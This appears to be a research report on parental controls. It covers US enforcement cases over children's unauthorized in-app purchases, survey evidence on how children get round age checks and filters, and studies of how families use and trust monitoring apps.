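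The plain cap works better than the third rule for a parent who approves everything without looking. It would hold the total to $30, while that parent would spend $130 under the third rule and $140 under the first. The third rule does give the parent a better chance of noticing the expensive item, because that item would be the only request that month instead of one of 21.

The third rule needs both the $5 threshold and the cap. With only the threshold, a child could buy $100 of game currency without asking by splitting it into 20 purchases of $5. The cap stops the child after six of them.

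## Enforcement cases over purchases children made without permission

In the early 2010s, a parent who typed a password for one purchase on Apple's, Google's or Amazon's app store could unknowingly let a child keep buying for 15 minutes or more. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, brought cases against all three companies in 2014. In 2022 it brought a similar case against Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite.

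The app store cases relied on a US law against unfair business practices. As the FTC explains, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant harm.

Apple, Google and Epic settled, so no court tested the FTC's allegations against them. Amazon fought its case, and in April 2016 federal judge John Coughenour ruled that it had billed parents unlawfully. The evidence is therefore strongest against Amazon.

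### Purchases that needed no password

When Google introduced in-app purchases in March 2011, a box showed the child the item and its price. According to Ad Law Access' *Google to Refund at Least $19 Million Over Kids' In-App Purchases* (2014), the child could clear the box by pressing "Continue," and in many cases Google then charged the account holder without asking for anything else. Google did not check whether an adult had seen the price.

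When Amazon launched in-app purchases in November 2011, it also required no password unless the parent had already turned on parental controls. Many of the children's games were labeled "FREE." The only warning during the download process was near the bottom of a long description, according to *Amazon Found Liable For Billing Parents For Children's Unauthorized In-App Charges* (Fitzpatrick, 2016). In the game Ice Age Village, the screen for buying "coins" and "acorns" with real money looked much like the screen for spending them, according to the FTC (2014). One mother reported $358.42 in charges by her daughter, and other parents said children who could not read had bought things by pressing buttons at random.

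In March 2012, Amazon began asking for a password for single purchases above $20. A child could still make any number of smaller purchases without a password, because Amazon had not capped total spending.

Epic's case involved adults as well as children. The FTC alleged that players could be charged when they tried to wake the game from sleep mode, or when they pressed a nearby button while trying to preview an item (Fortune, 2025). It also alleged that Epic let children run up charges without their parents' permission (FTC, 2025). These allegations concern purchases that nobody had approved, so they do not involve an authorization window.

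### One password, many purchases

iClarified's *Apple Settles With Federal Trade Commission Regarding App Store In-App Purchases* reproduces a response in which Apple said the 15-minute window dated from the App Store's launch in 2008 and was there to make the store easy to use. Apple added in-app purchases in 2009 and the window covered them too, so a parent who entered a password to install a game also gave the child 15 minutes to buy things inside it.

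In March 2011, Apple started asking for the password again at the first in-app purchase, but entering it opened a new 15-minute window in which further purchases needed no password. *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* (2014) describes the prompt as a generic password request that did not mention the window. Apple disclosed the window only in its terms and conditions. The FTC alleged that the prompt often did not even explain that the password would complete a purchase.

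Items generally cost between 99 cents and $99.99, and a child could buy any number of them while the window was open. One parent reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game Tap Pet Hotel.

Suppose a parent enters the password at 4:00 for a 99-cent item and hands the phone back to the child:

| Time | Price of the item | Does Apple ask for a password? | Total charged |
|---|---|---|---|
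| 4:00 | $0.99 | Yes, and the parent enters it | $0.99 |
| 4:04 | $9.99 | No | $10.98 |
| 4:09 | $49.99 | No | $60.97 |
| 4:14 | $99.99 | No | $160.96 |
| 4:16 | $99.99 | Yes, and the parent refuses | $160.96 |

The parent agreed to one purchase of 99 cents, but Apple treated the password as agreement to everything the child bought in the next 15 minutes, which added $159.97. The parent needed to know what the password covered. A stronger password or a fingerprint check would not have helped, because the right person had entered the correct password.

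With Google's 30-minute window, the purchase at 4:16 would also have gone through. Google had added a password request in mid- to late 2012, but according to the FTC (2014), the new box contained no information about the charge. The original box had shown the price but had not asked for a password. A parent can give informed consent only if the system both shows the price and checks that an adult is approving the purchase.

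From February 2013, Amazon asked for a password if a purchase was over $20, if the child tried to buy a second item within five minutes, or if parental controls were on, according to Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases* (2016). After someone entered the password, further purchases often went through for the next hour. The five-minute rule was probably meant to catch children buying several things in a row, but a parent who entered the password could give the child an hour to buy more.

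Parents would not have learned much from experience about how long the window lasted. According to the FTC's complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News, the window ranged from 15 minutes to an hour, and Amazon's changes reached different devices at different times.

### What the companies had to change

The FTC's settlement with Apple required "express, informed consent" but did not ban authorization windows. Under the definition in the Federal Register's *Apple Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2014), the account holder has to take a step that authorizes the charge, such as entering a password, close to both the purchase and a clear explanation of the charge. Apple also has to design the process so that the person consenting is likely to be the account holder and not the child.

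Apple can still accept one password for 15 minutes of purchases if it explains this beforehand. The order therefore requires informed consent to charges but not a separate approval for each one. Apple has to show the explanation only once on each device. A parent who reads it may forget it within a few months, and the other parent may never see it.

Google's settlement also required express, informed consent. Both companies had to let customers withdraw their consent to future charges at any time, according to the FTC's announcement of Google's final order. Digital Trends reported that Google had already made its 30-minute window optional in March 2014.

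Coughenour refused to order further changes at Amazon. He found that by June 2014 Amazon clearly informed customers, through its prompts, about in-app charges and what they were agreeing to. First-generation Kindle tablets still allowed purchases of $1 or less without a password. Amazon had stopped selling them in 2012 and no longer updated their software, so children in families that still used them could make these purchases without permission.

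Phys.org (2016) reported that by November 2016, all three app stores required a password for in-app purchases unless the customer had chosen to buy without one. Parents did not have this default protection when Google and Amazon first introduced these purchases.

Epic's settlement requires it to get a player's affirmative consent before charging. The FTC said Epic had locked players out of their accounts for disputing unauthorized charges, and the settlement bans this too.

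### Refunds

Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million. If customers claimed less than the minimum within a year, the company had to pay the difference to the FTC.

Before the FTC sued, Amazon told the agency that it had already refunded parents who complained and was prepared to go to court, according to Newsday. It later argued that its generous refunds meant customers had suffered no injury. Judge Coughenour rejected this argument because many customers had probably never noticed the charges, and those who did had to spend time getting their money back.

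The FTC wanted Amazon to pay a lump sum of $26.5 million. Judge Coughenour instead ordered a year-long process for parents to claim refunds, according to Fortune's *Judge Reaches Verdict on Amazon Purchases Made By Kids Without Parents’ Permission* (2016). When the case ended in 2017, the law firm Davis+Gilbert put the refunds at up to $70 million, though parents may have received much less.

Amazon had until June 1, 2017, to open the claims process, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Minute Order* (2017). By then, more than five years had passed since the first purchases. The FTC had warned that parents might forget which charges their children had made. Judge Coughenour, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc*, thought this less serious because the claims site would show customers their potentially eligible transactions. A list of transactions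 can remind parents of a purchase, but it cannot show whether they or their child made it.

Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds, separately from a $275 million fine over children's personal data. The FTC sent players 629,344 payments worth more than $72 million in December 2024 and another 969,173 worth more than $126 million in June 2025 (FTC, 2025). The two rounds came to about $198 million, leaving roughly $47 million. The FTC closed the claims process in July 2025 and planned more payments for 2026, after reviewing the remaining claims.

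Those totals do not show how much children spent without permission. The fund also compensates players of any age who were charged for items they did not want, and people whose accounts Epic locked after they complained to their credit card company.

### Why complaints do not give a rate

Apple received at least tens of thousands of complaints about children's purchases. Joshua Wright, the only FTC commissioner to vote against the Apple settlement, argued that these came from a tiny share of Apple's customers. He calculated that even 200,000 complaints among 50 billion app downloads would be four per million downloads.

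Ramirez and Brill replied that total downloads were the wrong comparison, because the case concerned only games that children were likely to play. They added that many affected parents never complained. Some had lost only small amounts, and others were probably put off by Apple's policy that all sales were final.

They correctly argued that Wright's figure is a poor measure of the risk to a family whose child plays these games, but they didn't offer a better one. A useful rate would compare the purchases children made without permission with all the purchases children made while a window was open, and the number of complaints measures neither.

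In the Amazon case, the FTC used the share of password attempts that were wrong, 42.03%, to estimate the share of purchases that children made without consent. Judge Coughenour found the figure too inflated for calculating damages, according to PYMNTS's *Judge: $26M Ruling On Amazon’s In-App Charges Too High*. One problem with the estimate is that adults also mistype their own passwords.

Enforcement cases are also a selected group. Regulators tend to pursue companies whose customers have complained, so the cases show little about similar controls that worked well, but they can show what a company knew. In December 2011, a month after Amazon launched in-app purchases, its employees were already calling the situation a "near house on fire," which a survey of parents could not have uncovered.

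### Shorter windows mean more prompts

Wright also argued that Apple's window was convenient for most customers. In his speech *The Economics of Digital Consumer Protection* (2014), he said that the overwhelming majority used the same system to make purchases they had properly authorized. Ramirez and Brill answered that Apple could keep the window and explain it in a few words on the existing prompt. This answers Wright's objection about cost well, but a parent who reads the explanation still has to choose between convenience and control.

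Suppose a child buys a 99-cent item every five minutes for an hour, starting at 4:00, and the parent approves every prompt. Each window starts when the parent enters the password.

| Length of window | Prompts in the hour | Purchases the parent did not approve individually |
|---|---|---|
| No window | 12 | 0 |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 10 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 11 |

If every purchase needs its own approval, as with Ask to Buy today, the parent sees each one, but 12 prompts in an hour may cause approval fatigue. If one approval covers a full hour, the parent gets only one prompt but is unaware of almost everything the child buys in that time.

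Coughenour held that asking for consent was compatible with a smooth experience, and thought a clear notice and request at the start could be smoother than Amazon's changing prompts. That is true for a parent who is happy to allow purchases for a period, but it does not help one who wants to approve a single item without answering a prompt for every small purchase afterward.

A spending limit could help that parent. If each password entry allowed up to $12 of purchases in an hour, the child in the table could buy all 12 items for $11.88 after one prompt. In the earlier example, the child could have bought the $0.99 and $9.99 items, but the $49.99 item would have required the password again. The FTC's order against Apple required no such limit, so a parent who agreed to a properly explained 15-minute window could still face unlimited charges.

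## Surveys and usage figures on adoption and circumvention

In a 2025 US survey by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit, 47% of parents used screen-time controls on smartphones, 46% used controls on desktop computers and 35% used them on game consoles, according to the California State Assembly. The three groups overlap, so the figures don't show how many parents use at least one control. A parent who set one bedtime limit years ago also counts the same as one who reviews every setting each month.

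Platforms have reported much lower figures, though these are now old. In March 2024, NBC News reported that fewer than 1% of minors on Snapchat and on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, had a parent using the platform's monitoring tools. On Instagram, parents supervised fewer than 10% of teenagers' accounts at the end of 2022. Both figures appear in the California State Assembly's paper.

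The gap between FOSI's figures and the companies' is smaller than it looks, because FOSI counted parents and the companies counted young users. If a mother limits her son's phone but never links her account to his Discord account, FOSI's survey counts her as using controls, but Discord's figures don't count him as having a linked parent. Linking accounts also takes more work than limiting one phone, since teenagers use an average of 40 apps, according to a study by the University of Michigan and Common Sense Media.

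Meta's 97% figure for Instagram's Teen Accounts counts teenagers who kept the default restrictions, with or without a supervising parent, so it is not an update of the earlier 10% figure.

Parents who use a control may not have it on every device their child uses. *Parents' Survey* (Chestnut, 2025) covers 1,001 US parents who all used filtering or blocking software, but only 69% said it was enabled on the devices their children could use. The figure was lower for teenagers, at 63% for ages 13 to 15 and 65% for ages 16 to 18.

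Many parents set limits without software. In a UK government survey from May 2026, only 2% of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds said they did not try to limit what their child did online. This rose to 6% for ages 13 to 15 and 22% for ages 16 and 17. Ofcom (2025), the UK communications regulator, found that 45% of parents of 3- to 17-year-olds who go online discussed online safety with them at least every few weeks. Parents who don't use a tool have therefore not necessarily given up. Some may find the tools too hard to use, and others may prefer a household rule.

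### Getting round age checks in the United Kingdom

Most of the recent figures on circumvention are about age checks run by platforms rather than parental controls. A child who enters a false birth date to open an account misleads the platform but may not break any limit their parents set.

Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks to keep children from the most harmful content on services they are likely to use. Such checks include inspecting an identity document or using software to estimate age from a face, but not asking the user to tick a box. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a survey to find out whether children were getting round the checks, and BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026) reports the results for 2,299 children aged 11 to 17.

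Of these children, 39% said they had got round an age check at least once, 14% had tried and failed, and 43% had never tried. So about three in four of those who had tried had succeeded at least once. This share can differ from the success rate per attempt, because a child who failed nine times and then succeeded once counts as a success. Among children aged 11 and 12, 28% had succeeded, compared with 43% of older children.

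The question behind the 39% covered any check at any time in the child's life, including tick boxes, so the figure also doesn't measure how often the checks required by the new law fail. A 17-year-old who, at age ten, claimed to be 13 would count, even though that was years before the law took effect.

Most of the circumvention children described involved checks that accept the user's word. Among children who had got round a check, 63% had pretended to be someone else, or 24% of all children. The most common method was giving a false date of birth (45%). Fewer used a parent's or relative's identity details (11%), altered images or disguises (6%), or someone else's identification (5%). Of the children who had got round a check, 60% had also encountered a stronger kind, such as a face scan, but this does not mean they had got round that one.

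Children who have encountered age checks tend to rate the technically stronger ones as more effective. Of those who had to upload a government identity document, 86% thought this was effective at keeping people their age out, and 73% thought the same of facial age estimation. Most of those who had encountered a tick box (54%) thought it was ineffective.

YouthLink Scotland's *Age Checks Helping Make Online Experiences Safer for UK Children* cites an Ofcom finding that, among children whom services had asked to prove their age, the share who encountered a highly effective check rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026. As these checks replace tick boxes, false birth dates will probably matter less, and the survey's findings on how children get past age checks will go out of date.

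BMG Research found that 53% of children had deliberately chosen a website, app or game to avoid a check. It found that 37% had picked one because it had no check, and 34% because the check would be easy to pass. The 53% figure is separate from the finding that 53% had ever tried to get round a check.

It probably overstates how many children reached something they were too young for. Among those who picked a service with no check, the most common choices were online games (52%) and chat or messaging apps (38%), and 32% named online shopping. Only 28% named social media they were too young to use. BMG Research acknowledges that some children may have been thinking of sites that didn't need a check.

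### VPN use is a poor measure of evasion

A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in a country where a check doesn't apply. VPN sign-ups rose by 1,400% within hours of the UK's rules taking effect, according to press reports cited by the California State Assembly. Ofcom, as quoted by BMG Research, found that daily users of VPN apps in the UK doubled to about 1.5 million and then fell to 900,000 by November 2025. Neither figure separates children from adults, who also face the checks.

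Asking children directly gives a more modest result, with 26% saying they had used a VPN. Their most common reason was privacy (30%), while 22% used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. Among current users, 43% had a VPN that their parents paid for. When BMG Research asked about "settings or tools" that change a child's apparent location, 10% of all children said they had used them to get past an age check.

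Among VPN users, 56% had got round a check by some method, compared with 33% of children who had never used a VPN. The VPN may not be the cause, since children who install one may know more about software or be keener to reach restricted content. VPN users were also older, but age explains only part of the difference.

### What children say would stop them

BMG Research asked the 823 children who had got round a check what might make them less likely to do it again. They could choose more than one answer:

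| Possible deterrent | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Checks that are harder to get round or seem more accurate | 44% |
| A permanent ban on the account | 40% |
| A notice to parents if the child tries | 39% |
| A better understanding of the risks | 36% |
| Worry about getting into trouble with parents | 36% |
| Nothing | 12% |

The survey's executive summary describes the top three as the choice of "a large majority," but none of them reached half. Respondents were also predicting their own behavior, and a teenager who says that a notice to parents would put them off may not be put off when a friend recommends a game.

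On the other hand, the question left out children who had never got round a check. Some of them may already hold back because they expect their parents to find out, so the effect of notices on children as a whole could be larger than 39% suggests. A notice also takes a parent less effort than an approval request, since the parent doesn't have to decide anything before the child can continue. Google and OpenAI already send parents a notice when a teenager ends supervision.

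Children who had got round a check learned how mainly from friends their own age. The share who did so is given as half in the survey's summary but 59% in the detailed results. Siblings probably help too, since 54% of children in households with four or more children had got round a check, compared with 35% of only children. A parent who closes a gap on one child's phone may therefore be dealing with a workaround that a whole class at school knows.

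### Australia's under-16 accounts

On December 10, 2025, Australia began requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considered ten platforms to be covered, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Children and parents face no penalty. The law restricts only accounts, so a 13-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in.

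*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents from just before the law took effect until about three months afterward. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using at least one restricted platform, mostly through their own accounts. Of these users, 66% had encountered some kind of age check, most often a request to state their age. Among under-16s, 15% to 19% had used a fake account, 6% to 11% a private browser, and 2% to 3% a VPN or similar service.

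The researchers, based at the University of Newcastle in Australia, also tried to measure the law's effect by comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over. Apart from the law, a few months of age should make little difference, so a sudden jump in social media use at 16 would suggest that the law was working. They found no clear jump, but the estimate for daily use was too imprecise to rule out a large effect or confirm a small one. It rested on only 87 adolescents near the cutoff, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 92 percentage points to a rise of 83.

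Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those 16 and over. This pattern is consistent with the law having a modest effect, but the groups were small enough that changes of this size could also be due to chance.

The sample was not representative. The team recruited families through social media advertisements, mailing lists and its earlier trials, and 67% of the adolescents lived in New South Wales. Two Australian health bodies, Preventive Health SA and Healthway, funded the work, according to BMJ Group (2026).

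A larger survey, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), measured account ownership and platform use separately. It covered 803 children aged 10 to 15, surveyed before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. YouTube is responsible for much of the gap between use and account ownership, since 73.6% of children used it at the second survey but only 23.3% had an account there.

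The figure of more than 85% from Barnes and colleagues is the share of children who still used the platforms, including some who watched without an account, which the law allows. It therefore doesn't measure how many evaded the law.

Among children who held an account before the law, about seven in ten still held one three months later. The eSafety Commissioner asked the 357 children who had accounts at that point why they still had them, and some gave several reasons:

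| Reason for still having an account | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% |
| The child used another method, such as makeup or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped | 10.9% |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| The child used a VPN | 7.4% |

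Most of these children needed no technical workaround. Half explained that no check had taken place, so they had nothing to circumvent. Some children may also have entered a false age years earlier, for example at nine, to get an account on a platform for teenagers. One parent said her daughter's accounts had stayed active even though the girl had signed up with her real date of birth.

The eSafety Commissioner blames the platforms. This conclusion suits its role as the regulator enforcing the law against them, but other evidence also points to them. AdNews' *Most under 16's remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey by the commercial data company Pureprofile, in which 78% of under-16s were still using social media platforms. Only 31% had ever had a face scan to check their age, and nearly half of those said they had passed as older than 16.

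A low rate of workarounds can mean that a control is weak. Australian children had little reason to install a VPN while their old accounts still worked. If platforms begin to check ages seriously, more children will probably try to get around the checks, and that increase would not show that the checks had become worse.

### What parents say about filters

There is less evidence on how often children get round parental controls themselves. The polling company J.L. Partners surveyed the 1,001 parents in Chestnut's report in January 2025. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, commissioned the survey, which covered parents of children aged 4 to 18. Chestnut works for Heritage and has argued elsewhere for laws requiring pornography sites to verify ages. The report concludes that filters alone are not enough.

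Eighteen percent of the parents said their child could turn off or get round the filtering software. The share was 23% for ages 16 to 18, 21% for ages 13 to 15, 15% for ages 10 to 12, 13% for ages 7 to 9, and 16% for ages 4 to 6. Few four-year-olds can disable a filter on purpose, so some parents may have been thinking of a child doing it by accident, and others may have answered carelessly. The figures for older children may be unreliable for the same reasons.

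The question was about ability, so it counts a teenager who knows the passcode but has never used it the same as one who turns the filter off every night. In a closer measure of behavior, 15% of parents said their child had deliberately viewed online pornography while a filter was in place. This figure doesn't measure only circumvention, because filters sometimes miss sites, which a child can then view without bypassing anything. Another 17% said their child had come across pornography by accident with the filter on.

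Almost a third of the parents (32%) said their child used unfiltered devices outside the home, mainly at school or at friends' houses, and 14% weren't sure. Fewer parents thought their child could get around the filter, so for many families the more common problem is probably devices without one.

Chestnut also writes that 48% of parents admit the tools block obscene content "rarely or only some of the time." The detailed results are more favorable, with 51% of parents saying they thought the software always worked, 42% most of the time, 6% some of the time and 1% never. The 48% consists mainly of parents who said it worked most of the time. No technical test of the software accompanied these answers.

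### What children leave out and parents miss

Children have reasons to hide circumvention from a survey and to boast about it. BMG Research usually questioned a parent first, who then passed the device to the child, and the child may have worried about who would see the answers. One result may reflect this worry. Four percent of all children said they had used location-changing tools to get past a check, after telling the interviewers earlier that they had never used a VPN. The researchers suggest that the later question did more to reassure children that nobody would see their individual answers. Some of the 4% may have answered truthfully both times, since a child can change a phone's region settings without a VPN.

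Researchers can check some survey answers against a second source. Barnes and colleagues collected screenshots of recorded social media use from some of their participants, and these agreed with the time the adolescents had reported. The match supports the figures on hours of use but does little to confirm answers about fake accounts or borrowed identification, which a screen-time record would not reveal.

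Online panels consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys, and families on them may be more comfortable with technology than others. That could raise both the share of parents who use controls and the share of children who get round them. BMG Research weighted its results to match UK children by age, gender, country and social class, but neither weighting nor a large sample can correct for differences nobody measured.

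Parents often don't know that their children have got round age checks. In the UK survey, 39% of children said they had done so, but only 25% of parents knew their child had, and 20% of parents said they didn't know either way. In 14% of all matched parent-child pairs, the child had got round a check and the parent was unaware of it. So more than a third of the children who had got round a check did it without their parent knowing. This was more common among older teenagers and children who had set up a VPN themselves.

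Among Australian parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who didn't know about that use rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the new law, according to the eSafety Commissioner. The rise occurred among parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some parents may have assumed that the ban had worked and stopped asking, or children may have become more careful to hide what they were doing. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

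The 18% in the Heritage survey has the same weakness because it comes entirely from parents. A child who gets round a filter is also likely to keep the parent from noticing, so the true share may well be higher. The UK figures can't reliably correct it because they concern age checks. A mother who doesn't know that her son typed a false birth date on a gaming site might still notice at once if he turned off her filter.

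### Four types of circumvention

These surveys use different categories, but most of what they describe falls into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Figures for age checks | Figures for parental controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | The control acts on wrong information about who the user is | BMG Research: 24% of UK children had pretended to be someone else | None in these surveys |
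| Another device or account | The child moves to a device or account without the limits | Barnes and colleagues: 9% to 29% of Australian under-16s had used someone else's account | Chestnut: 32% of parents said their child used unfiltered devices outside the home |
| An uncovered route | The control is working but doesn't apply to the way the child gets in | BMG Research: 53% of UK children had chosen a service to avoid a check | None in these surveys |
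| Help from an adult | An adult gets the child past the control | BMG Research: 4% of UK children had a parent's help | None in these surveys |

The table omits the 18% of parents in the Heritage survey who said their child could bypass the filter, because the question didn't cover how. Percentages can't be compared between rows, since they come from different countries and questions. Access to an unfiltered device gives a child a way around the filter, but not every child uses it.

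Each type needs a different fix. A platform can reduce false identity by better checking who is using the account, for example with the documents and face scans that children themselves rate highly. Those checks don't stop a child from using a friend's unrestricted tablet. To prevent that, the limits have to apply on every device the child uses, which is difficult when the device belongs to someone else. The California State Assembly cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of parents said their child under 12 used a smartphone, most often the parent's own, so a young child may have access to an unrestricted device at home.

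Where controls miss a route, such as purchases outside Google Play's billing system, they need to cover more. A stricter rule on one service can also push children toward services with no rule. Between the two Australian surveys, the share of children using Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. The eSafety Commissioner cautions that this may be an ordinary change in taste.

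Help from an adult is the hardest type to interpret. In Australia, 10.9% of the children who still had accounts said a parent had helped them get around the age restriction. This is circumvention, because the age limit is a legal duty on the platform and a parent has no power to waive it. If the parent had instead set a limit on the child's phone and then lifted it, that would be an override, which parental controls are meant to allow. A survey with only a question about whether children had "got past a restriction" would count both cases.

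## Interviews and design studies on usability and trust

Interviews can show why a control failed, which surveys usually can't. In one interview, a mother looked through her 15-year-old daughter's phone and asked about Braino, a game she said she had never seen. Her daughter answered that she had already shown her mother the game. The mother had agreed to it and then forgotten. If researchers had only surveyed the mother, she might have reported Braino as an app installed without permission.

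For *From Parental Control to Joint Family Oversight*, Akter, Godfrey and colleagues (2022) interviewed this pair and 18 other pairs of parents and teenagers. Nineteen pairs are too few to estimate how often parents forget what they have approved. But the Braino case shows a weakness of approval requests, since a parent can give real consent and still not know, months later, what is on the phone.

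### What children write about the apps that limit them

*Safety vs. Surveillance* (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 736 Google Play reviews by children aged 8 to 19. The reviews covered 37 apps, such as Net Nanny and Qustodio, that parents install to filter or monitor a phone. The researchers identified the children's reviews in a set of 29,272, partly by searching for phrases like "my mom." Of the children's reviews, 76% gave one star and 14% gave five. The children's average rating was 1.8 stars, compared with 3.7 for the remaining reviews, which came mostly from parents.

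The 76% is a share of reviews, so it doesn't mean that three in four children hate parental controls. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that online reviews attract people with extreme opinions. A single app also received 29% of the children's reviews.

The reasons children gave are more useful than the ratings. In 35% of the 581 one- and two-star reviews, children complained that the app was too restrictive, and in 23% that it invaded their privacy. In another 14% they objected that parents were using an app instead of talking to them, and in 14% they described faults such as crashes or a drained battery.

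These complaints call for different remedies. One child couldn't open a homework website, and another couldn't look up puppies. Their parents probably never meant to block either, so a more accurate filter would help. It wouldn't help the child who felt "stalked" because her mother could follow her conversations with her father and her best friend.

Some of the 155 more favorable reviews came from teenagers who had installed an app on their own phones to cut down their screen time. Others came from children who liked being able to negotiate with their parents, or who had received a tablet only because the app was on it.

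Two child reviewers had found ways around their controls. One, a 15-year-old, boasted of bypassing an app in under five minutes. The other knew how to get past a pornography filter but chose not to because they wanted to keep their parents' trust.

### Three ways the apps differ

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Protection or Punishment*, examined whether families' opinions depend on how an app works. The team, from the University of Oxford, installed 58 popular Android apps and tried each one first as a parent and then as a child. The apps differed in three main ways:

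| Difference | One extreme | Other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity: how precisely a parent can control or monitor | All or nothing (40% of apps) | Separate settings for each app or website |
| Feedback or transparency: what the app tells the child | No sign of the rules (14%) or of the monitoring (nearly a third) | Reasons why something is off limits (6%) |
| Support for parent-child communication | No way for the child to negotiate a rule (54%) | Screens for setting rules together (4%) |

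The team then read 3,264 reviews that discussed particular features, 2,518 from parents and 746 from children.

Both groups preferred moderately granular controls, such as limits by category or age rating, or alerts only about suspicious activity. Some parents disliked all-or-nothing controls because their children needed the internet for homework. But separate settings for every app were also a problem, and a working mother of three wrote that parents like her had no time to go through the apps one by one. Another parent felt the only choices were to let a five-year-old watch anything or to ban the whole video platform. Controls that require too many decisions can therefore lead parents back to all-or-nothing bans.

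Poor transparency led children to misread the controls. One child kept getting blank pages and couldn't tell whether the rules or a fault caused them. A child who can't tell the difference can learn the limits only by running into them, and a parent reading the activity log could mistake this for attempts to get around the filter. Explanations helped even when children disagreed with them. One child disagreed with an app's reasons "all the time" but took them as a sign of respect.

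Children also liked being able to question a rule. One child described setting the rules with both parents and sending a request whenever a limit seemed unfair. About 18% of the apps let children send such requests, though each one gives the parent another approval request to answer.

Reviews can't show that a design caused a family to get along better, because parents who choose an app that lets families set rules together may already talk more with their children. Wang and colleagues drew no conclusions from the numbers of positive and negative reviews, and they also warn that bots may have written some of the reviews.

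A three-week field study with 15 parent-child pairs gives somewhat better evidence. *Authoritative by Design* (Dumaru, Perry and Al-Ameen, 2025) compared a conventional restrictive app with the researchers' own, in which children earned screen time by doing chores and discussed the rules with their parents in a chat. Participants preferred the new app and reported fewer conflicts. Three weeks is short, though, and the novelty of earning screen time may wear off.

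### Parents and teenagers as equals

The study with 19 pairs tested a more radical design, in which parents and teenagers have the same powers and neither can change the other's settings. The design, an Android app called Co-oPS (Community Oversight of Privacy and Security), lets them see which apps are on each other's phones and what each app has permission to use, such as location or the camera. They can comment on what they find or hide some of their own apps.

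The teenagers were 13 to 17 years old. Each pair tried Co-oPS during one video call of up to two and a half hours, so their opinions were first impressions.

Parents liked seeing their teenagers' apps but were uneasy about giving up control. Six of the 19 parents wanted to be able to remove an app or deny a permission on their teenager's phone themselves. Five said they disliked an app that treated them and their children as peers. Thirteen wanted the option to hide their own apps but didn't want their teenagers to have it.

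Twelve of the teenagers liked being treated as equals, but 14 didn't want to check their parents' apps. Some felt it wasn't their place, and a 13-year-old said that parents "need their space." Others assumed their parents were already careful. Few wanted to use this power over their parents, so most probably liked equality because it limited their parents' power over them.

The teenagers' comments also depended on whether their parents were present. The researchers interviewed the first six pairs together, then separated parents and teenagers for most of each later session. Teenagers who discussed the hiding feature away from their parents tended to be less critical of it. Those who did criticize it often talked about what other teenagers might hide, not about themselves.

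*Evaluating the Impact of Community Oversight for Managing Mobile Privacy and Security* (Akter, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer trial, in which 101 people in 22 groups of relatives, friends or coworkers used the Co-oPS app for four weeks. Their ratings of trust and of awareness of each other's security habits rose, but only six participants were under 18, so the trial adds little about families. The researchers excluded data from another 29 people who dropped out after the first week, so the results may leave out those who liked the app least.

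### When the child understands the phone better

Parental controls can be hard to set up, even for a well-informed parent. The California State Assembly quotes the psychologist Jean Twenge, who called configuring the safety controls on a Mac "a day-long exercise in frustration." It also cites a complaint that the settings in most social media apps are "buried or hard to use," but this comes from BrightCanary, a company that sells monitoring software to parents. A child who reviewed Net Nanny wrote that their father had spent many hours trying to make it work. These anecdotes don't show how many parents give up.

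Some parents who need help with parental controls may have nobody to ask at home except their child. In 14 of the 19 families in the Co-oPS study, the teenager was the most tech-savvy person and helped the others with their devices. This was general technical help, so it isn't evidence that teenagers set up the controls that limit them.

One mother said her 16-year-old son was the person "we all call when we're stuck." She also disliked Co-oPS because it didn't let her change the settings on his phone. If it had, she might still have needed him to explain which settings to change.

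If a child configures a control, the parent may be unable to tell whether it is working. The child will know where the gaps are, and even an honest child can make a mistake that nobody notices. In the study, 17 of the 19 parents said they would remove an app or change a permission immediately if their teenager warned them about it. Only six teenagers said they would act that quickly on a parent's warning, while the other 13 would check it first. Parents who act without checking can't catch advice that is mistaken or that happens to suit the child.

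However, technical skill is different from good judgment about danger. Fourteen parents found something worrying among their teenager's apps, often because they didn't recognize an app or feared that strangers could use it to contact their child. Teenagers were better at spotting suspicious permissions. Eleven found some on a parent's phone, while only six parents found any on their teenager's. Teenagers may also be less expert in security than their families think. *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (Akter, Park and Wisniewski, 2025) describes a month-long study of Co-oPS in which teenagers mostly received help and adults mostly gave it.

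The safest controls for a less expert supervisor are those that require little expertise, such as the strict default settings of Instagram's Teen Accounts. Notifying the parent directly when someone turns off a control would also help, because the parent could let the child do the setup and still find out about later changes.

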